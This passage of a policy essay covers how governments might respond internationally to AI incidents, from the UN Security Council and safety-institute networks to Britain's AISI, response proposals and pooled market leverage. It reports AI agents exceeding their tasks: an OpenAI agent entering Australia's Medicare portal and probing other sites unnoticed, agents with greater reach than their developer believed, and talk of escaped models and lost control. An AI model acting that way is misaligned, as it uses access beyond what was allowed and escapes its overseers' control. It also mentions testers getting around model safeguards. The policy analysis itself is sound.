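The UN Security Council could act without waiting for countries to ratify a treaty, because its decisions can bind every UN member. For example, it imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after North Korea had left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon. But a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, can therefore each block any order against their own companies.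 The Council could more plausibly act against a developer in a smaller country, if all five permanent members agreed or abstained.

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Council on AI and, according to the Associated Press, warned of its risks. A briefing can put a subject on the Council's agenda but does not oblige anyone to act.

The UN also has two newer bodies for AI. Scholefield and colleagues note that UN members promised in 2024 to create an international scientific panel. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The job of the panel's 40 experts is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. The dialogue lets governments, companies and others exchange views. Neither body has the power to inspect a data centre or order a developer to stop.

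The panel could still help a future treaty by giving governments a shared account of an incident, if developers let it see the evidence. But its standing in Washington is weak. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against.

### Whether a severe incident would make agreement easier

Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may act on AI only after seeing concrete harm. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 supports this view. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and, with Britain, signed and ratified a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. A bad enough AI incident could similarly frighten both parties in Congress and the governments of the United States and China, especially if it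 damaged both countries and neither could blame the other.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, partly because they were hard to detect from abroad and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Fear made the leaders willing to sign but did not solve the verification problem. After an AI crisis, governments would probably also agree first on what they could already check, such as the location of the largest data centres. A ban on dangerous research would be much harder to agree on.

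Covid-19 is the best evidence for the opposite view. It killed millions of people, and the American and Chinese governments blamed each other for its origin, which is still disputed. Members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, four months after Trump announced that the United States would leave the organisation.

An AI incident could easily go the same way if the victim's government took it for an attack. Each side might conclude that it needed more capable AI to defend itself, or start planning sabotage. Politicians who had called for a treaty before the incident could then be accused of helping the enemy.

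The incidents of 2026 have led to both cooperation and friction between the United States and China on a small scale. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel. Two months after that, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. None of the incidents killed anyone or seriously damaged either country, so they are weak evidence of how the two would respond to a catastrophe.

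The most important difference between the two precedents is probably whether both sides could establish the cause. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew whose missiles were in Cuba, but nobody has proved to the satisfaction of both the US and Chinese governments where Covid-19 came from. An AI incident is more likely to lead to a treaty if investigators from both countries can examine the same logs soon afterwards, and they would need to have permission before the incident happened.

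Governments might also learn from a test rather than a disaster. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that evaluators design experiments whose results would persuade policymakers by themselves. One example is a controlled trial of whether AI could help non-experts make a biological weapon. American and Chinese scientists could agree on the trial's design in advance, so that neither government could easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda.

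## Coalitions and networks that can begin without the superpowers

States with few AI chips and no frontier developers can prepare for incidents together without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a treaty. They can share testing methods, evidence and emergency plans. They can also bargain jointly with developers, but this is harder because each state risks losing products and investment.

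### The network of safety institutes

A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, already links ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member. Nor are Taiwan and the UAE, despite their importance in making and hosting AI chips.

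The new name fits the members' work. Shortly before meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. It explains how to decide what a test is for, how to draw out a model's full abilities and how to keep records that let others compare results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by individual members. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems rather than models alone, and France's wrote about what to test first when time and computing power are short. The members plan to work on agents next.

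None of these tasks involves a live incident. The members have not announced any duty to warn one another or a shared contact point, and the network has no authority over developers. In the hypothetical case of an agent overwriting hospital records in Kenya, the affected state, the home state and the main supplier state would all be members, but Kenyan officials would still have to work out whom to contact.

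The network's testing work could still be useful in an emergency. If two institutes keep records in the same way, one can repeat the other's test of an escaped model and rely on the result. Canada's institute favours evaluators being open about their methods but withholding sensitive material, such as data on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Institutes would have to make a similar distinction when exchanging evidence about an attack.

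### Britain's testing and its missing powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is probably the network's strongest member. According to the AI minister's parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), AISI had tested more than 30 models from leading companies by April 2026. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American testing centre's annual budget at about $10 million, an eighth of AISI's. Lee and Hedlin's figures give the American centre a larger budget, about a sixth of AISI's.

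But AISI cannot order a developer to do anything. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, stresses that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before its release or hear about an incident. It also leaves open what happens when AISI thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees.

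Such a disagreement may already have occurred. In June a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch, some of which could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the peer's complaint that Anthropic had gone ahead with a release anyway. A minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models before launch. Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses between the test and the release, so this does not prove that it was reckless, but it alone decided whether any fixes were good enough.

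The committee wants a separate regulator with legal powers, and AISI would supply it with evidence. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reports that the regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and tests, block a release, and suspend a service whose risks the company could not control. The committee also wants developers to report both incidents and near misses.

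Some of these powers would apply more widely than others. Britain, like any country where an AI service is offered, can suspend that service for its own residents. It could order a pause in training only if the staff or the machines were in Britain. That might include work at London-based Google DeepMind, but not a test that OpenAI runs in California. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. It also warns that Chinese open-weight models could spread widely through the British economy because they are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

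The government has been slower to legislate. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but noted that AISI already received early access to recent models. His point was a reasonable defence of voluntary testing before release but a weaker answer for incidents, because a company that gives testers early access may still take a month to report a break-in.

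In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet identified them. AISI can help study such an attack, but it cannot make a developer search its records for the account responsible. Police could seek those records through the criminal law, but that usually takes longer.

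Burnham's response combined new duties for operators of computer systems with requests to developers. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says a cyber security bill will cover data centres and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would strengthen Britain as both a host state and an affected state. The statement only asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with testing.

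### Prepared plans and response teams

After the Grok episode, Just Security proposed a rapid response network in which safety institutes would exchange data within 24 to 48 hours. That would be fast enough to help with spreading misuse or a hidden copy of a model, but too slow for the first hours of an attack. The 24 to 48 hours would also begin only once an institute learned of the incident. Australia's institute would have had nothing to send in June 2026, because OpenAI had not yet noticed that its agent had entered the Medicare portal.

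In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) assume that strong international rules may become possible only after a crisis. They therefore want governments to draft agreements now and keep them ready. Each draft would set the main obligations and how to enforce them, but would be divided into parts so that governments could activate the ones that suited the crisis. "Red lines" agreed beforehand would determine when to activate them.

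Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a group of powerful greenhouse gases to the treaty protecting the ozone layer. American officials had drafted a text years before other governments were ready to accept it. The example shows that an early draft can save time, but the amendment had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. The ozone treaty already had members, meetings and enforcement rules, and the United States was promoting the change rather than resisting it.

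Wilkinson and colleagues propose teams of technical experts who would diagnose the threat during an emergency and help contain it across borders. They think the network of safety institutes is the best host for these teams, but would begin with allies who already share intelligence, such as the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). They would also give the institutes a formal role in crises and let governments impose temporary restrictions when defined conditions are met, subject to court review.

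Wilkinson and colleagues' best evidence for expert teams is the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which a malicious program locked computers around the world, including many in Britain's National Health Service. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the national response, largely through informal contacts, and an independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying an internet domain name. No government had to ask the attackers' home state for help. But the researcher relied on a weakness in the program itself, and an AI agent running on a developer's servers may have no similar weakness that outsiders can use. WannaCry also led to few new international arrangements, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

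### When to call other governments

Prepared teams need to know which incidents they should respond to. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado offer eight criteria that an official or developer would apply in order. Three kinds of event trigger an immediate response, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of a model's weights; and a developer's loss of control over a model. The criteria apply to the Medicare breach as follows.

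| Criterion | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| Is it out of scope, for example because it is military? | No |
| Does it meet one of the immediate triggers? | Arguably, because OpenAI's agent broke in without the company knowing |
| Does it belong to a pattern? | Yes; OpenAI's agents had also probed other public sites |
| How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels? | Probably low; the portal held only aggregate statistics |
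| Does containing it require several countries? | Apparently not; the agent had finished |
| Is there irreversible harm beyond the affected country? | None known |
| Does it reveal a poorly controlled risk to others? | Yes; other governments run similar websites |

The third answer determines how strongly governments would respond. If an agent that exceeds its task counts as a loss of control, the breach calls for an immediate international response. Otherwise it would probably lead only to an alert under the last criterion, which covers near misses. Gomez and Machado list loss of control among the areas with the weakest definitions, so two officials could apply the criteria honestly and reach different conclusions.

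Either answer would have helped Australia, because a rule requiring an alert as soon as OpenAI recorded the breach would have saved up to 29 days. The alert could also have warned other governments to check their own portals.

Gomez and Machado compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's reporting law and found several ways a rule can miss an incident. It may require confirmed harm that the developer can't see from its own records. It may treat each event separately when the harm appears only in the total. Or it may depend on a legal question that nobody can settle quickly, such as whether a company has infringed fundamental rights. They suggest choosing measurable substitutes in advance. For a continuing harm such as sexual deepfakes, officials could set a normal level and respond when the number rises fast enough above it.

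### An early warning system modelled on banking

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators began to monitor risks building up across many banks as well as the health of each one. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes doing the same for AI systems that developers use internally. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work at several others before any of them has finished investigating.

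In Mehta's system, developers, researchers and government testers report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a national coordinator. The coordinator sends each report to a standing group for that kind of threat, with a prepared plan for isolating networks or revoking access. A second part of the system adjusts safeguards to the risk. It estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do by multiplying three numbers:

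*compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, would score 4 × 10²⁵. If the same model ran in a sandbox with a reach of 0.01, its score would be 50 times lower. The score is therefore too low when reach is underestimated, as in the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents' actual reach was far greater than OpenAI believed. Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models and recalculates the score when their reach changes, but the recalculation depends on someone noticing the change.

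A further measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's inner workings counts as 1, and an hour with only the public version counts as 0.2. On those weights, 1,000 hours of testing by AISI on the public version would count as 200. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, but they roughly show how much outside testers lose when a developer or its government refuses closer access. Models with less testing, or with less consistent behaviour under pressure, would face tighter isolation, more audits and slower deployment.

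The banking model is attractive to smaller states because it has no global regulator. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets common standards, and national supervisors apply them and recognise one another's work. The EU's AI Office and AISI could begin in the same way. However, the United States helped write the Basel standards. Foreign banks also generally need a local licence, whereas AI developers can sell their services over the internet without one. Mehta also admits that neither of the American bodies he would use as coordinator has authority to demand reports, so he proposes a voluntary trial.

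*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests an even simpler first step. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan with a public authority, stating what they would do in a given scenario and which resources they would use. The authority could then find gaps before an emergency, such as a hospital expecting its cloud provider to isolate an agent while the provider waits for a court order.

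The proposals depend on the home state to different degrees.

| Proposal | Who would run it | What it needs from the home state | What still works if the home state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response network | Safety institutes | Permission to share a developer's records | Affected states can compare their own logs |
| Chatham House's protocols | Governments and allied response teams | Pressure on the developer to stop the model | Joint investigation, and shutdowns on members' own territory |
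| Gomez and Machado's criteria | Developers, regulators or institutes | A duty on developers to apply them | Members can alert one another to what they find themselves |
| Mehta's early warning system | A coordinator in each country | Reports from inside the developer | Outside tests of public models, and reports from developers in member states |
| Mengesha's registry | A public authority | The developer's own plan | Plans from hospitals, agencies and local cloud companies |

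A developer may still share information about an incident when its home state refuses to. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach without waiting for an order from Washington, and it could have sent the same notice to a group of institutes. The proposals would be harder to carry out if the United States forbade the company to share its records, or if the company chose to say nothing. Members could then protect their own networks and shut down machines on their own territory, but they might never learn whose agent they were fighting.

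### Pooling markets, sites and chips

States that want more than a developer chooses to offer would have to bargain with something the developer wants. Wilkinson and colleagues note that middle powers, such as Canada, India, the Netherlands and the UAE, can provide neutral meeting places, hold swing votes and control critical points in the supply chain. A coalition could combine pressure over a developer's access to customers, data centre sites and chips.

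Market access is the easiest form of leverage to pool. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have roughly 760 million people, more than twice the population of the United States. If they provided an assumed 30% of a developer's revenue, closing all six markets for a year would cost it ten times the highest fine the EU's AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models. A company with rich investors might accept the loss for a while, but the six could make a much greater threat together than any of them could alone.

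Data centre sites could give a coalition leverage because developers are short of power. Countries other than the United States and China host only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so the leverage from existing sites is modest, but the coalition could also withhold permission for new ones. Members would promise not to undercut each other, so that a company could not escape Australia's proposed standards by moving its project to Canada. This would work poorly without the Gulf states. The UAE has promised the United States closer cooperation in exchange for chips, and it has little reason to refuse sites to the developers who are its best customers.

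Cutting off the chip supply would be the strongest threat and the least believable. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together slow every leading developer within months. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and the companies in all four countries rely on American customers and technology. A cutoff would also destroy the sales of these countries' own most valuable firms. It is hard to imagine their governments imposing one over anything short of a catastrophe.

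### The risks of closing a market together

Suppose a developer would have to spend $1 billion a year to meet the demands of a six-member coalition, and it earns $220 million a year in each member's market. Losing five markets would cost it $1.1 billion a year, so it would comply. Losing four would cost $880 million, so it would do better to hold out. One member could therefore keep its market open and the developer would still comply. That member would keep the developer's service and perhaps gain investment from the company in return. But if two members did this, the developer would not comply, and the other four would have lost the service without getting what they demanded.

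Cooperation would be even harder in practice because the members would not know how much compliance would cost the developer. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contributed money to avoid a climate disaster. When they were unsure how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. A coalition would need to agree in advance on what would trigger a closure, and to reopen by joint decision. Otherwise the developer could make members separate offers, as xAI did when the three Asian countries that had blocked Grok restored access one by one.

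Dependence on American models is a greater obstacle. Hospitals, banks and ministries that have built a model into their work can't replace it in a week. Some users would switch to Chinese open-weight models, so a closure meant to make AI safer could reduce the coalition's control over it. Britain would also risk losing the early access to models that AISI relies on, because companies grant it voluntarily.

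The US government could then retaliate with tariffs or export restrictions on chips and models. It threatened Britain over a possible ban on X, and American export controls have already delayed the EU's testing of Mythos. A member waiting for an American chip licence or a trade deal would face the most pressure to leave.

A narrower measure would be much less disruptive. Members could leave existing services alone but refuse to admit a developer's next model, or to buy it for public bodies, until the company agreed to report incidents and accept outside evaluators. Customers would miss only an upgrade, while the developer would lose new business to competitors. This could plausibly get developers to accept reporting rules, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already told Australia they would support. It would probably not persuade a developer to stop training, because falling behind its rivals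 could cost it far more than a delay in six markets.

### Capacity or restraint

Many proposals for middle powers involve building more AI rather than restraining it. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough argues that Britain could gain influence by working with open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. More compute at home would let Britain test models, serve its own public bodies during a dispute and bargain as a host of data centres. But open-weight models are the hardest to contain after an incident, so this approach could make the problem worse.

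On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" aimed at restraint in AI. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign it at a summit in November 2027, during Britain's presidency. 10 Downing Street lists four principles: people must be able to see when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check their work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which Britain can do without anyone's agreement.

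The Guardian's Robert Booth, quoted in The Week, compares Burnham to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister who acted as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. But Macmillan had a nuclear arsenal, and Britain gave up its atmospheric tests under the 1963 treaty. Burnham has much less to give up, because most of the frontier models and the machines that run them are outside Britain.

The G20 includes both the United States and China and normally decides by consensus. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, as the Associated Press reported, so a compact he would sign might contain very little. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is gathering evidence on a global convention. Within three months of its report, it wants ministers to publish their aims for the G20 presidency, including cooperation on incident reporting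 and access to models. It also wants them to assess the options for a treaty. If the G20 could not agree on a strong text, Britain could offer that text to willing governments as a separate agreement. Those governments could exchange logs and admit one another's response teams from the first day, and apply the same conditions to new models once each government had passed the necessary law.
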